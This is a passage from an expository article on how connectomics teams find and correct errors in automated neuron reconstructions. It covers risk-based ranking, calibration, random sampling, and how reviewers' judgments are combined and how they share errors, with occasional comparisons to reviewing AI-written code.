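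ContactCut corrects a merge that someone has already located. It lists the nearby places where the segment's small building blocks touch. For each contact, it puts the two touching blocks on opposite sides and calculates how the rest of the segment would divide. Contacts less than a micrometre apart can produce very different divisions, so the program ranks the complete divisions and chooses one.

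Ko and colleagues compared the results with proofreaders' past corrections. For each of the two pieces, they divided the volume shared by the software's version and the human version by the total volume the two versions covered together, so a perfect match scores 1. ContactCut averaged 0.657 on mouse data, compared with 0.598 for the best of the simpler methods that also divided a network of small blocks. Leaving the merged segment untouched scored 0.358, so 0.657 is less impressive than it may sound. In a subset of cases where every method gave a usable result, ContactCut put at most a tenth of the volume on the wrong side 42% of the time.

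A single automatic cut is therefore often wrong, but the program can offer a small set of alternatives. This set includes a simpler default division, which scored 0.641 on average, and five others. The best of the six averaged 0.826. Someone who could reliably recognise the best option would get a much better correction without drawing it. Ko and colleagues did not time people choosing between the options, so it isn't yet clear how much work this would save.

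### What people miss when they see only a small piece

Proofreaders who review proposed joins can't correct an error that the software doesn't show them. In an example from Plaza, the segmentation had broken a neuron at a thin branch, leaving two pieces that each looked like a complete cell, so only a detailed inspection would have found the connection between them. In SynAnno's survey, the lowest rating was for finding synapses that the detection software had missed, with four of seven users satisfied. The users pointed out that they would have to travel along entire sections of a neuron to find these reliably.

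A narrow view also hides a neuron's overall shape, which the hemibrain proofreaders relied on to recognise merges. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026) tests whether models can detect merges in fly tissue from three image slices, each about 1.5 micrometres across. The average neuron in the fly's optic lobes has a cable length about 460 times that width. Two merged cells might look continuous in such a small window, even if the combined object has two cell bodies and would look absurd in a wider view.

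Proposed joins suffer less from this problem. Huang and colleagues trained a model on about one micrometre of surrounding tissue, and adding information about the segments' wider shapes and connections improved it only slightly. The images next to a possible join often contain most of what a reviewer needs. It makes sense to show reviewers a small area when they judge joins and a much larger one when they look for merges.

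After working through the larger fragments, the visual-system team's proofreaders inspected whole neurons for inconsistencies. They examined several cells of the same repeating type together, because a missing or extra branch stands out when the neighbouring cells all have the same form. An expert neuroanatomist then reviewed every neuron before approving it. Because several people saw each cell, one could catch an error that another had missed.

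Other tools let people keep the larger structure in view while they work. SynAnno places a rotating model of the neuron beside the synapse tiles, and a reviewer can enlarge any tile or open the full image volume at the same spot. *Probe-EM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a segment the proofreader has chosen and searches around its loose ends for pieces that might continue it. The proofreader sees the reconstructed neuron grow and can check each suggestion against the rest of the cell.

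In a small trial of Probe-EM, three experienced annotators proofread five neurons each. Their average time per neuron fell from 38.1 to 24.6 minutes, with individual savings of 44.5%, 36.7% and 18.9%. Their mean F1 score rose from 0.865 to 0.922, but most of that gain came from one annotator, whose score rose from 0.827 to 0.974. The tool looks for missing pieces and does not repair merges, so these savings apply to the easier of the two problems. Without a human check, its F1 score was only 0.544 when it traced neurons outwards from their cell bodies.

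People who review AI-written code one change at a time face the same loss of context. They can judge whether each change works, but they may not notice that two changes conflict. If the AI left out a security check, there may be no change that reveals the omission. Someone still has to read the whole finished program and ask what is missing.

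## Choosing which cases people see first

Software can propose many more corrections than people have time to check. Huang and colleagues report that the segmentation of the male fly's nervous system had about 90 million segments, and any two that touch could be parts of the same neuron. A team has to decide which pairs proofreaders should check first and which will go unchecked.

Proofreaders waste little time on false alarms if they start with the joins most likely to be right, and they catch the most damaging errors early if they start with the largest segments. Plaza combined likelihood and segment size in a single score called risk.

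### Probability multiplied by impact

The score comes from the split term of variation of information, the sum of −p log₂ p over a neuron's pieces. Suppose two neighbouring segments have a and b synapses and really belong to one neuron. Their shares p are then a/(a+b) and b/(a+b). Multiplying the sum by the neuron's a+b synapses gives the impact of joining the two segments:

impact = −a log₂(a/(a+b)) − b log₂(b/(a+b))

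The full measure also divides by the number of synapses in the dataset, but that number is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect the order. A team that cares about volume can use voxels for a and b instead.

Joining the segments reduces the error only if they do belong together. A classifier trained on examples with known answers estimates the probability p of this from the images. Then:

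risk = p × impact

If the probability is accurate and the proofreader answers correctly, the risk equals the average amount of error that checking the pair will remove. Three imaginary pairs illustrate how the ranking works.

| Synapses in the two segments | Probability that they belong together | Impact | Risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 and 200 | 0.05 | 780 | 39 |
| 100 and 20 | 0.30 | 78 | 23 |
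| 20 and 20 | 0.50 | 40 | 20 |

The pair at the top is probably two separate neurons. Someone who checks 20 pairs like it will find, on average, one that needs joining, but that join removes 780 units of error. Checking 20 pairs like the one at the bottom would produce ten joins and remove only 400 units.

The formula also favours large neurons when the missing piece is the same size. Attaching a one-synapse fragment has an impact of 4.8 if the neuron has ten synapses and 11.4 if it has 1,000. Plaza accepts this, partly because a larger segment is probably closer to being a complete neuron. Someone who studies small neurons might disagree, since losing one synapse in eleven matters more than losing one in a thousand. Dividing each impact by the size of the joined neuron would rank the smaller neuron first.

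Reviewers of AI-written code could use the same arithmetic. A change to a payment system with a 2% chance of a serious fault may deserve attention before a change to a help page with a 30% chance of a typo. Impact would be harder to estimate for code, though, because someone would have to judge how much damage a faulty line could do. Connectomics teams can estimate it with little extra work because their software has already counted the synapses in each segment.

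### Large segments with a small one between them

A small segment sometimes separates two large parts of a neuron, and joining it to either part looks unimportant. Suppose each large part has 500 synapses, the small segment has five, and each of the two contacts has a probability of 0.4. Scored separately, each contact has a risk of only 16.

In *Minimizing Manual Image Segmentation Turn-Around Time for Neuronal Reconstruction by Embracing Uncertainty*, Plaza, Scheffer and Saunders (2012) dealt with this problem by calculating probabilities along whole paths. They multiplied the probabilities of the contacts, which assumes the contacts are independent. In the example, the path has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Joining two segments of 500 synapses each has an impact of 1,000, so the risk for the path is 160, ten times the risk for either contact alone.

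Plaza's later method uses the same idea. The proofreader judges the contacts along the riskiest path, and after each answer the software updates the segments and the list of remaining pairs. If the proofreader rejects the first contact, that path disappears and the other contact may no longer be worth checking.

A great many paths can connect two segments. The 2012 software used only the most probable one, and the team found that adding others made little difference to the results.

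Path probabilities also guard against a mistake that software can make when joining segments automatically. If two neighbouring contacts each have a probability of 0.6, a program that accepts everything above 0.5 will make both joins. But the chance that both are correct is 0.36, so the combined segment probably contains a false merge.

### Setting a threshold

Proofreaders using Plaza's method check every pair whose risk is above a threshold, k. To set k, the team chooses the smallest split it considers important and calculates its impact. For synapses, Plaza chose a two-synapse neuron split into two one-synapse segments, which gives k = 2. At this threshold, a proofreader sees a one-synapse fragment next to a 1,000-synapse neuron only if the probability that they belong together is above about 18%. If the neighbouring neuron has ten synapses, the probability has to be above 41%.

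Plaza found it harder to choose a threshold for volume. Segments of 25,000 voxels looked important, but in the test data people also had to consider segments as small as 3,500 voxels to cover 90% of the neurons adequately. The value of k ranges from 7,000 to 50,000, depending on the starting size. Plaza acknowledges that the choice was often based on what looked reasonable.

The order in which a team checks cases makes little difference to the finished map if it can afford to check everything above the threshold, but it matters much more if the money might run out partway through.

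### Tests of different rankings

In the 2012 paper, Plaza and colleagues tested an earlier version of the ranking on single images from four kinds of tissue. They wanted people to answer the most useful questions and software to then finish the segmentation, so they ranked each pair by how much a yes or no answer would change their estimate of the segmentation's quality. The estimate came from the classifier's probabilities and needed no ground truth.

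A program that always answered correctly replaced the proofreader. The table gives the percentage of touching pairs the program had to judge before reaching the stopping point.

| Tissue | Ranked by expected change | Ranked by probability alone | Random order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fly larva | 25% | 41% | 78% |
| Fly medulla | 46% | 67% | 95% |
| Fly lobula | 38% | 53% | 83% |
| Mammalian retina | 2% | 27% | 37% |

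The retina needed so few answers because its estimated quality started at 84% and the target was 90%. The random order had the same target, so that comparison is fair. The probability ranking instead stopped once people had judged every pair with a probability between 10% and 90%, and some of its apparent disadvantage comes from this different stopping rule. When the team measured actual agreement with the ground truth, ranking by expected change and ranking by probability performed similarly on the larva and the lobula, and ranking by expected change was much better only on the medulla.

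The 2014 tests of the risk score used a cube of fly medulla, 500 voxels on each side, with ten different starting segmentations. Plaza compared four ways of ordering the segment pairs. One started with the pairs most likely to belong together and ignored their size. Two used risk calculated from volume, one for neighbouring segments and the other along paths, and the fourth used risk calculated from synapses.

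When Plaza measured the result by volume, ordering cases by probability did almost as well as the volume-based orders for the first 2,000 decisions. When the measure was synapses, the synapse-based order did far better than the other three. Plaza's explanation is that the classifier was more confident about large segments, probably because they share more boundary, which provides more evidence. Putting confident cases first therefore put large segments first, which worked well for volume. But many synapses are on thin branches, where the classifier was less confident.

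This result is a reason to be wary of sorting work by a model's confidence alone. Confidence may reflect how much evidence the model has about a case, which can have little to do with the case's importance.

Plaza also tried the volume-based and synapse-based rounds in different orders. Starting with volume reduced the number of pairs to check by about 2% and made the average shared boundary about 6% larger, which should make the pairs easier to judge. The differences were small, but the team adopted this order for its full reconstruction. It also skipped joins that would make a neuron form synapses with itself, since such connections are rare.

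Better probabilities improve any of these rankings. Huang and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 decisions that proofreaders had made on the male fly and tested it on another 20,000, of which about 4,000 were correct joins. Proofreaders who reviewed only the network's 4,000 highest-scoring proposals would find about 3,600 of these, or 90% of the correct joins from a fifth of the proposals. Ranking by the scores from the original segmentation software, which had produced the proposals, was much less useful.

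### Simpler orders in large projects

Large fly projects have mostly used simpler rules. In FlyWire's early phase, research groups proofread the neurons they wanted to study. Professional proofreaders then did most of the remaining work in the order that Dorkenwald and colleagues describe:

1. All segments in the central brain with a detected nucleus.
2. The remaining segments, from the most synapses down to a cutoff of 100.
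3. Any other segment with at least one connection of 15 or more synapses.

The synapse count is a rough measure of impact, and the rules don't include the probability that a segment contains errors. Leaving that out was reasonable because most of the large segments needed work. Those in the second group usually took one to five edits, so a model that predicted which ones contained errors would have saved little time.

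The last rule selects small segments that have strong connections. A segment with 60 synapses qualifies if 20 of them are with the same partner, but a segment with 90 synapses, each with a different partner, does not. FlyWire's five-synapse rule would have excluded many of the scattered connections anyway.

*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes a similar order. Proofreaders started with segments that had nuclei and with the nerve fibres visible in cross-sections of the nerves and neck. They then worked through orphan fragments with more than 100 outgoing synaptic links, largest first. For the male fly, Berg and colleagues set the cutoff at 100 connections and lowered it to 50 in the central brain and the right optic lobe. Proofreaders could not attach everything above the cutoff, and 5,329 orphans with at least 100 connections remain in the finished map.

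Other projects choose by location or cell type. In a zebrafish spinal cord described by Martinez and colleagues, proofreaders start with the segments that cross one image slice in the middle of the tissue and trace them in both directions. This leaves some regions much better proofread than others. In Eyewire II, Ströh and colleagues concentrated on the complex ganglion cells and had finished only 29% of the amacrine cells when they reported their results.

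A fixed cutoff makes it clear what people have reviewed. A researcher using the male fly map knows that people looked at every fragment of the original segmentation with more than 100 connections. With a risk threshold, a large fragment can go unreviewed if the software gives it too low a probability. But a fixed cutoff wastes effort when most of the large items are already correct. Fixed cutoffs therefore suit the early stages of a project, when errors are common, and risk thresholds become more useful as errors get rarer. People who review mostly correct AI output are often closer to the later stage.

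### Confident errors

A ranking by risk depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose the software gives the pair with 1,000 and 200 synapses a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.05. Its risk falls from 39 to 1.6, which is below Plaza's threshold of 2, so no proofreader will see it.

Plaza and colleagues ran into this problem in 2012 when they tried a cruder classifier on the larval tissue, one that used only the average value along each boundary. The segmentation's estimated quality reached the 90% target, but its actual agreement with the ground truth did not. The classifier had been wrongly certain about many pairs, so the simulated proofreader had skipped them.

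The obvious safeguard is to check calibration, which means comparing the stated probabilities with how often the pairs actually belong together. About one in 20 of the pairs given a 5% probability of belonging together should do so. Plaza's classifier did well on this test. Where it was confident that a boundary was real, it tended to be slightly too cautious, which gave proofreaders some unnecessary work but did not hide errors from them.

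Low probabilities need the most careful checking, because a small mistake there can remove a serious case from the list. Distinguishing 5% from 0.5% takes several hundred pairs with known answers. A sample of 300 would contain about 15 correct joins if the rate were 5%, and one or two if it were 0.5%.

Teams also have to repeat the check on each new dataset. *ConnectomeBench2* (2026) reports that its model is well calibrated on data similar to its training set, and that measuring how far new data differ from that set can predict where calibration will fail.

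Accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar tissue, especially for merge errors. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* trained several networks on mouse and fly data and tested them on human and zebrafish data. It averaged the accuracy on cases with and without an error, so random guessing would score 50%. One standard image network scored 86.1% on merge errors in mouse tissue but only 59.8% in human tissue. Sorting by its scores would rank human merge errors not much better than chance. The best of the adapted vision-language models, which process both images and text, still scored 77.3% on the human merges.

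### Errors that never become candidates

Some errors have no score because the software never proposes a correction. Focused proofreading mostly covers joins that the segmentation software nearly made, so people may never see a pair that wrongly got a very low score. The 90% figure from Huang and colleagues describes only the correct joins among the proposals and does not measure how many joins were missing from them.

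False merges are even easier to miss. Plaza's ranking considers only joins, so the proofreaders recorded any false merges they happened to see and fixed them in a separate pass. Haehn and colleagues did search for false merges, but their method produced too many possible boundaries for anyone to inspect, so they showed users every suspected false split but only the suspected false merges above a probability cutoff.

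One remedy is to propose more candidates. For orphan fragments, Huang and colleagues considered every place where an orphan touched a proofread neuron, whatever the original score. This approach adds many wrong candidates, so it needs a good model to sort them, and it still misses cases where the two pieces don't touch.

It also helps to choose cases for human review using several criteria based on different kinds of evidence. Plaza's team followed its two ranked rounds with a third in which proofreaders examined every disconnected segment that contained a synapse or was above a certain size. A small fragment with synapses must belong to some neuron, so if it is disconnected, a connection is missing, even if the software can't determine where the fragment belongs.

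Cell nuclei provide another check. Berg and colleagues found that 98.9% of the 141,780 nuclei they had assigned to neurons were part of a proofread cell. Few of the rest probably belonged to neurons that the synapse cutoff had excluded, because only 0.6% of the neurons with an attached cell body consisted entirely of fragments below the cutoff. The team therefore estimates that proofreaders had already worked on more than 99% of the neurons with unattached nuclei but had not connected them to their cell bodies.

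The brain-and-cord map shows why one rule is not enough. Its software detected an average of only 36.6 outgoing synaptic links per Kenyon cell, a type of neuron involved in memory. Kenyon cells in the brain that FlyWire mapped have about 200 each, and the brain-and-cord team suspects that its own software misses many links. Even a complete Kenyon cell would therefore usually fall well short of the cutoff of 100 outgoing links. Proofreaders could still find these cells because they also checked every segment with a nucleus.

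A review system can also combine different signals into one probability. *Morphological Error Detection in 3D Segmentations* (2017) describes a detector for merge errors and suggests updating its output with evidence from synapses. If one segment has two kinds of synapse that normally occur on different types of neuron, it may contain parts of two cells. Suppose the detector gives a segment a 5% chance of containing a merge, and mixed synapses are ten times as common in merged segments as in correct ones. Finding mixed synapses then raises the chance of a merge to about 34%. This calculation is valid only if the two signals are independent. If a damaged patch of tissue caused both, the second signal would add much less.

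Huang and colleagues tried something similar with predictions of which chemical each synapse releases, since a neuron usually releases the same one at all its synapses. A simple search produced too many false alarms. In FlyWire's data, such predictions are right for 87% of synapses, so a correctly traced neuron with 100 outgoing synapses would have about 13 that appear to release a different chemical.

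Editing records can also trigger a review. FlyWire's system flagged a neuron if it had changed substantially since someone marked it complete and nobody had marked it complete again.

### Small errors that add up

Ranking pairs one at a time can hide a large problem that consists of many small ones. Plaza's extreme example is a neuron that the software has broken into single voxels. No single join between two voxels matters, but together the voxels make up the whole cell.

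The same thing can happen with synapses. If the software splits a neuron with 1,000 synapses into 1,000 pieces with one each, every pair of pieces has an impact of 2. Even a pair that certainly belongs together doesn't exceed the threshold of 2, so proofreaders would see none of them. The split neuron still adds almost 10,000 units of error, about 13 times as much as the split between 1,000 and 200 synapses.

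Plaza argues that such cases should be rare in a reasonable segmentation, where a few large segments make up most of each neuron. That may be true of volume, but a milder version of the problem is normal for synapses in flies. The male fly map has 84.6 million orphan fragments. About 58% of its 312 million incoming synaptic sites are not on proofread neurons, or roughly two per orphan. Hardly any of these fragments would be worth a person's time to review individually.

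Adding up the losses for each neuron makes them easier to see. Berg and colleagues calculate each neuron's downstream capture, the share of its outgoing synapses that lead to traced neurons. A perfectly traced cell can still have a low score because its partners are in fragments. A team could rank neurons or brain regions by this figure to decide which need better segmentation or more proofreading. Someone checking AI-written reports could similarly count the minor misquotations in each report, since each one may seem harmless but fifty in a single report show a serious problem.

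### Sampling the cases nobody flagged

Calibration checks and extra triggers can find only the kinds of error that someone has thought of. To find the others, people need to look at a random sample of the cases that no rule selected. FlyWire's team did something similar when it mixed randomly chosen neurons into a review of flagged ones.

The sample has to be fairly large to be reassuring. If people check 300 unflagged cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Among a million unflagged cases, that would mean 10,000 errors.

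What people sample also matters. Only about one in 16,000 of the male fly's orphans has 100 or more connections, so a random sample of 1,000 orphans would probably contain none. A better method is to pick unattached synapses at random and examine the fragments they are on. A fragment with 100 synapses is then 100 times as likely to be picked as a fragment with one.

Berg and colleagues found a weakness in their synapse detector by checking it against a random sample. People marked every synapse in 114 small cubes placed at random within 81 regions of the nervous system. The detector had missed many synapses in the lamina, the part of the visual system closest to the eye. Some synapses there looked different from those elsewhere, and the training data contained few examples of them. The team trained a new detector for the lamina and added the synapses it found. Without the sample, any ranking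 by synapse count would have placed fragments from the lamina too low.

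## Choosing reviewers and combining their judgments

After choosing which cases to check, a team has to decide who will check them, how many people will review each one, and what to do when reviewers disagree. Connectomics projects have used anywhere from one paid proofreader per block of tissue to 50 people tracing the same cell. Extra reviewers are good at catching slips, such as an overlooked branch, because different people tend to slip in different places. They help much less with mistakes that nearly everyone makes.

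### Volunteers, paid staff and experts

The first Eyewire was open to anyone. Kim, Greene and colleagues (2014) report in *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* that it had more than 100,000 registered players in over 130 countries, most with no formal training in neuroscience. A player received a small cube of retina with one piece of a neuron already coloured, and had to colour the rest of that neuron without colouring its neighbours.

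Players kept improving with practice over hundreds of cubes, or tens of hours, and the most accurate had often completed thousands. The top 100 players did about half of all the cubes, so in practice the open game was a way of finding a fairly small group of skilled people to do much of the work.

The hardest cells went to players who had passed a qualifying test. According to an EyeWire blog post, these players reconstructed 29 of the starburst cells, a type of retinal neuron, in the 2014 study. The study used 79 such cells, so paid laboratory workers presumably traced the other 50. Kim and colleagues describe their system as cooperation between a crowd and experts, and reject the idea that the crowd should replace the experts.

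Dorkenwald and colleagues started FlyWire's volunteer programme by inviting Eyewire's top 100 players, who had already proved themselves, to try the new system. These volunteers, who called themselves Flyers, later wrote a visual guide to cell types and built software add-ons. The other proofreaders were fly researchers and paid teams at Princeton and Cambridge. The paid teams included staff at two outside companies, SixEleven in the Philippines and Ariadne in Switzerland.

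Everyone started with an interactive tutorial and could then practise in the Sandbox, a complete copy of the data where mistakes did no harm. A coordinator tested newcomers before giving them access to the real map. Later, newcomers sent the coordinator sample edits from the Sandbox for review. FlyWire also introduced view-only accounts for researchers who only wanted to analyse the data.

Paid proofreaders trained further on an average of more than 200 cells each in a separate dataset, where trainers could compare their work with known answers and give feedback. They learned to recognise the odd shapes that false merges and splits produce, even without knowing the cell type, and to use structures inside a branch to follow it from one image to the next.

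How much training people need depends heavily on the task. In the guided proofreading study, novices answering yes-or-no questions achieved about two-thirds of the experts' improvement after eight minutes of preparation. Following a whole neuron is much harder, because the person has to notice every branch and keep deciding whether to go on.

Experts also make tracing mistakes. In a 2011 experiment, two experienced neuroscientists independently traced the same retinal cell, which had 0.8 millimetres of cable, and disagreed at 12 places. At ten of these, one of them had overlooked a branch, and the two quickly agreed once they looked again. Only one of the 12 needed close inspection. A second person with less experience might have caught most of these slips, so it makes sense to save experts' time for places where the images are hard to interpret.

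### Four ways to combine judgments

Teams have mostly used one of four arrangements.

| Method | People per item | How the team settles on an answer | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant tracing | 1 to 50 in tests | Keep a stretch of branch if the votes suggest that most people would follow it | One error per 83 micrometres with five people |
| Voting in Eyewire | Usually 5 to 10 | Players vote on each small piece | Much more accurate than any single player |
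| One reviewer plus spot checks | 1 | The reviewer's answer stands unless a later check overturns it | Reviewers agree on 98% of joins and about 90% of synapses |
| Successive editing | No fixed number | The latest edit stands, and experts settle disputes | 92% of input synapses found in six larval neurons |

The last column mixes different measures and different tissues, so it can't be used to rank the methods.

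### Redundant tracing

A procedure called RESCOP, published in 2011, combines several independent tracings of the same neuron. Each person places points along the middle of a branch, and the software joins them with lines to make a skeleton. Tracing took about six hours per millimetre of branch, roughly 50 times faster than outlining the branch in every image. This speed made it practical to trace the same cell several times, and the developers hired more than 80 undergraduates to do the work.

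The software then examines each short line in each skeleton. Another tracer who reached the same spot and continued counts as a vote for the line, and one who reached it and stopped counts as a vote against.

RESCOP usually accepts lines with less support than a simple majority. It uses all the votes in the dataset to estimate how easy different places are to follow. Most turn out to be obvious continuations, so when the votes at one spot are split, the more likely explanation is often that some people missed a real branch. In one example, RESCOP kept a line with two votes out of four and removed a line with one out of four.

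A simplified calculation shows why this can be sensible. Suppose people follow a real branch 80% of the time and wrongly follow a false one 10% of the time, and half of the possible branches are real. If two of four people follow a branch, it has a 76% chance of being real. If only one does, the chance is about 8%. A majority rule would reject the branch that two people followed, even though it is probably real.

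The developers tested the method by having 50 people trace one cell with about 600 micrometres of cable. They used the consensus of all 50 as the reference. On average, a single tracing differed from this reference at 15.5 places, a five-person consensus at 7.2, a ten-person consensus at 2.1 and a 25-person consensus at 1.0.

These figures probably overstate how well the larger groups did, because their members also helped to produce the reference. If most of the 50 people misread the same spot, their answer would still count as correct. RESCOP assumes that enough tracers would eventually agree on the correct answer, and its developers acknowledge that this assumption will fail in some places.

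Having everyone trace the whole neuron is also inefficient, because most of it is easy. For one group of retinal cells, the developers estimated that reducing the errors to one per cell would take 18 or 19 complete tracings. If extra people looked only at the places still in doubt, an average of about four would be enough.

*3-dimensional electron microscopic imaging of the zebrafish olfactory bulb* describes a project that followed this approach, starting with three tracings. Software compared the tracings, and an expert inspected each point where they diverged. The expert usually asked two more people to trace the area around that point, and overruled the tracers only in rare cases, mostly when the mistake was obvious. The team repeated this until no disagreements remained. The expert focused on the disputed points, while a group of more than 30 professional annotators did the tracing,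 according to *Methods for Mapping Neuronal Activity to Synaptic Connectivity*.

### Voting in Eyewire

Eyewire usually gave each cube to between five and ten players. The segmentation software had already divided the cube into small pieces, and the players' votes decided which of these belonged to the neuron. Kim and colleagues found that the consensus was much more accurate than any individual player.

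The game had no answer key for new cubes, so it scored players by how closely their colouring matched everyone else's. Agreement usually indicates accuracy, but a player who correctly coloured a branch that all the others missed got little credit for it. A company that rates its reviewers by how often they agree with colleagues would give them the same incentive to conform.

Mistakes in one cube could also affect later ones. A program looked for coloured branches that left the cube and created new cubes to continue them. If the consensus missed a branch that left the cube, the program would not create a cube to continue it, and players might never see the rest.

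Votes don't have to count equally. Kim and colleagues argue that a crowd does best when its expert voices carry further. If reviewers make independent mistakes on yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a reviewer with accuracy p is:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A reviewer who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 75% of the time gets 1.10. The better reviewer therefore outweighs two of the weaker ones (2.20 combined) but not three (3.30). An unweighted majority vote would side with the two weaker reviewers.

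To use these weights, a team has to know how accurate each reviewer is, which it can measure using cases with known answers. If it instead estimates accuracy from agreement with the group, it will give the most weight to reviewers who share the group's mistakes.

### One reviewer plus spot checks

Plaza preferred one proofreader per block of tissue. When several people judged the same proposed joins in a trial, they agreed just over 98% of the time, and the team decided routine double review wasn't necessary. The team added checks for unusual shapes and connections, and senior biologists inspected selected results. They revised some specific pathways, but many of the overall patterns did not change.

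Proofreaders agreed less often about synapses. *Annotating Synapses in Large EM Datasets* (Plaza, Parag and colleagues, 2014) describes marking them in the same tissue. A program suggested places where a neuron might send signals, and a proofreader confirmed, moved or removed each suggestion. Proofreaders agreed on close to 90% of these sites. The team still considered one person per block reasonable, and gave a small percentage of blocks to several people to keep measuring consistency.

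The order of the work also let the team get a second opinion with little extra work. After someone had confirmed the sending sites, a different person marked the receiving side of each synapse. That person had to look at the sending site anyway, so the team asked them to verify it. Other organisations could do the same. For example, someone who writes tests for an AI-generated program has to read the program closely, so they are well placed to question an earlier reviewer's approval.

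### Successive editing

In FlyWire, anyone with editing access could correct a neuron without a vote, and the correction stayed in place until someone changed it. Naming cells worked in much the same way. Users could add any number of labels to a neuron, and each label showed who had added it, so people who disagreed could contact one another. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that settling these disagreements improved the classification of cells.

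An open system allows many people to check each item, but it doesn't ensure that they will. When FlyWire's map was published, its community had contributed 133,700 labels for 114,209 neurons, so at least about 83% of the labelled neurons had only one label. A separate team also classified the neurons, which gave many of them a second opinion, but the community labels alone would be weak evidence that several people had agreed.

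In successive editing, later reviewers can use earlier work to see the whole neuron and its neighbours, and a correct tracing nearby can rule out a mistaken one. Schneider-Mizell and colleagues point out that people also tend to inspect each synapse at least twice, once while following the sending neuron and once while following the receiving one. However, an earlier answer may influence the next reviewer. Independent tracing avoids this by hiding other people's work.

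### The cost of consensus

Plaza objected that consensus tracing needs even more people than ordinary tracing, that experts may still have to verify the result, and that averaging several imperfect tracings could remove real features.

Schneider-Mizell and colleagues compared their usual method of successive corrections with a four-person consensus, which used RESCOP, on six fly larva neurons. The usual method took 26.37 hours and the consensus took 107.73 hours, about four times as long.

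The consensus method took more work and also found fewer synapses. Both methods found 1,001 of the 1,341 input synapses in the expert reference. Successive editing found another 229 that the consensus missed, and the consensus found 111 that successive editing missed, for totals of 92% and 83%. This fits Plaza's concern about lost detail, though it is unclear from the totals whether the consensus rule discarded the branches with the missing synapses or the tracers overlooked them.

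Consensus did help with one larger omission. Two of the four tracers had missed the connection between a pair of neurons, but it appeared in both the combined result and the version that people had corrected in turn.

The overlap between the methods gives a rough estimate of how many synapses both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, from two rounds of trapping. If the methods missed synapses independently, the number missing from both would be 111 × 229 / 1,001, or about 25. But faint branches are probably difficult for everyone, so the true number could be considerably higher.

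Plaza's argument has a reasonable reply. RESCOP's rule keeps many branches that fewer than half of the tracers found, so it doesn't simply average away fine detail. Teams can reduce the labour by sending only disputed places to extra people. Independent tracings also show where people disagree, which is lost when one person overwrites another's work.

The evidence favours successive editing when trained people trace fly neurons. Independent tracings make more sense when the tracers are inexperienced, or when a team is preparing ground truth and needs to know how reliable it is. In both cases, the extra labour provides information about the reviewers as well as a better tracing.

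### Three teams tracing the same neuron

*A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* (Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of whether people could reliably trace neurons in the images that FlyWire later used. The test combined independent work with successive correction. The researchers chose a Kenyon cell because its dendrites include some of the thinnest branches in the fly brain, about 40 nanometres across.

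Three teams reconstructed the cell's dendrites and the nearest part of its axon. Each team had one tracer and one proofreader, and none could see the others' work. An expert then prepared a reference version for comparison.

The teams made no mistakes on the backbone. Their only errors were missing twigs, one per 60.8 micrometres of cable, or seven to eight in a cell with 454 micrometres. All three teams found six of the cell's seven main inputs, and two found the seventh. A majority vote would have kept that input, but a project with only one team could have missed it.

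Zheng and colleagues had two people work in sequence and compared their error rate with the 83.4 micrometres per error that a five-person consensus had achieved in retina. The two did somewhat worse than the five, who worked separately, but with much less labour. The comparison is rough because the tissues were different.

The test covered one cell, and all the teams followed the same tracing method, which tends to leave out doubtful branches. The teams could have agreed with one another because they all omitted the same branches. The comparison with an expert's version offers some protection against this, but the expert worked from the same images.

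### Errors that reviewers share

The value of an extra vote depends on whether people make their mistakes independently. Suppose three reviewers answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong or if all three are. With an error rate of e, the chance of this is:

majority error = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

For e = 0.1, this gives 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%, so three fairly good reviewers would make fewer than a third as many errors as one.

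Now suppose that 5% of cases mislead everyone, perhaps because damage in the tissue makes two separate branches look continuous. If each reviewer is still wrong on 10% of all cases, each must be wrong on about 5.3% of the other cases. The majority of three is wrong on all of the misleading cases and on about 0.8% of the rest, for a total error rate of 5.8%. Adding more reviewers can't lower that rate below 5%.

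| Reviewers | Majority error if mistakes are independent | Majority error if 5% of cases mislead everyone |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

No number of extra reviewers can push the last column below 5%.

Shared mistakes also make reviewers look more reliable than they are. If two people answer yes-or-no questions and are independently right 90% of the time, they agree in 82% of cases. If another pair is equally accurate overall but 5% of cases mislead everyone, that pair agrees in about 91% of cases. A manager who looked only at agreement would think the second pair was better.

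The same arithmetic makes agreement on synapses hard to interpret. If reviewers made independent mistakes on yes-or-no questions, 90% agreement would mean that each was right about 95% of the time, and a majority of three would be wrong in 0.8% of cases. But reviewers who are right 90% of the time and share half of their mistakes would show almost the same agreement, and their majority would be wrong in 5.8% of cases. Telling these situations apart requires cases with known answers.

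In FlyWire, a program predicted which of six neurotransmitters, the chemicals that neurons release at synapses, each synapse used. It was right for 87% of individual synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that a majority vote across each neuron's synapses raised the accuracy to only 94%.

Independent votes would have done much better. Three independent votes that are each right 87% of the time produce a correct majority in about 95% of cases, and five do so in about 98%. Many fly neurons have a hundred or more outgoing synapses, and a majority of that many independent votes would almost never be wrong.

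The most likely explanation is that the program misclassifies most of the synapses on some neurons. If the synapses of an unusual cell type look like those of a cell that releases a different chemical, the program will make the same mistake at most of them. Some of the answers used for testing may also be wrong or incomplete, since certain fly neurons release more than one chemical. In either case, checking another hundred synapses from the same neuron will not help much. Asking one language model the same question many times has a similar weakness, and different models can share errors too.

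### How tools and data create shared mistakes

A list of suggestions can cause several reviewers to miss the same things. Plaza and colleagues had three experienced proofreaders search four blocks of tissue for synaptic sending sites, first without help and then with a program's suggestions. The suggestions reduced their total time from 38 to 27 hours, but the proofreaders found 2,478 sites instead of 2,915, and all three marked fewer.

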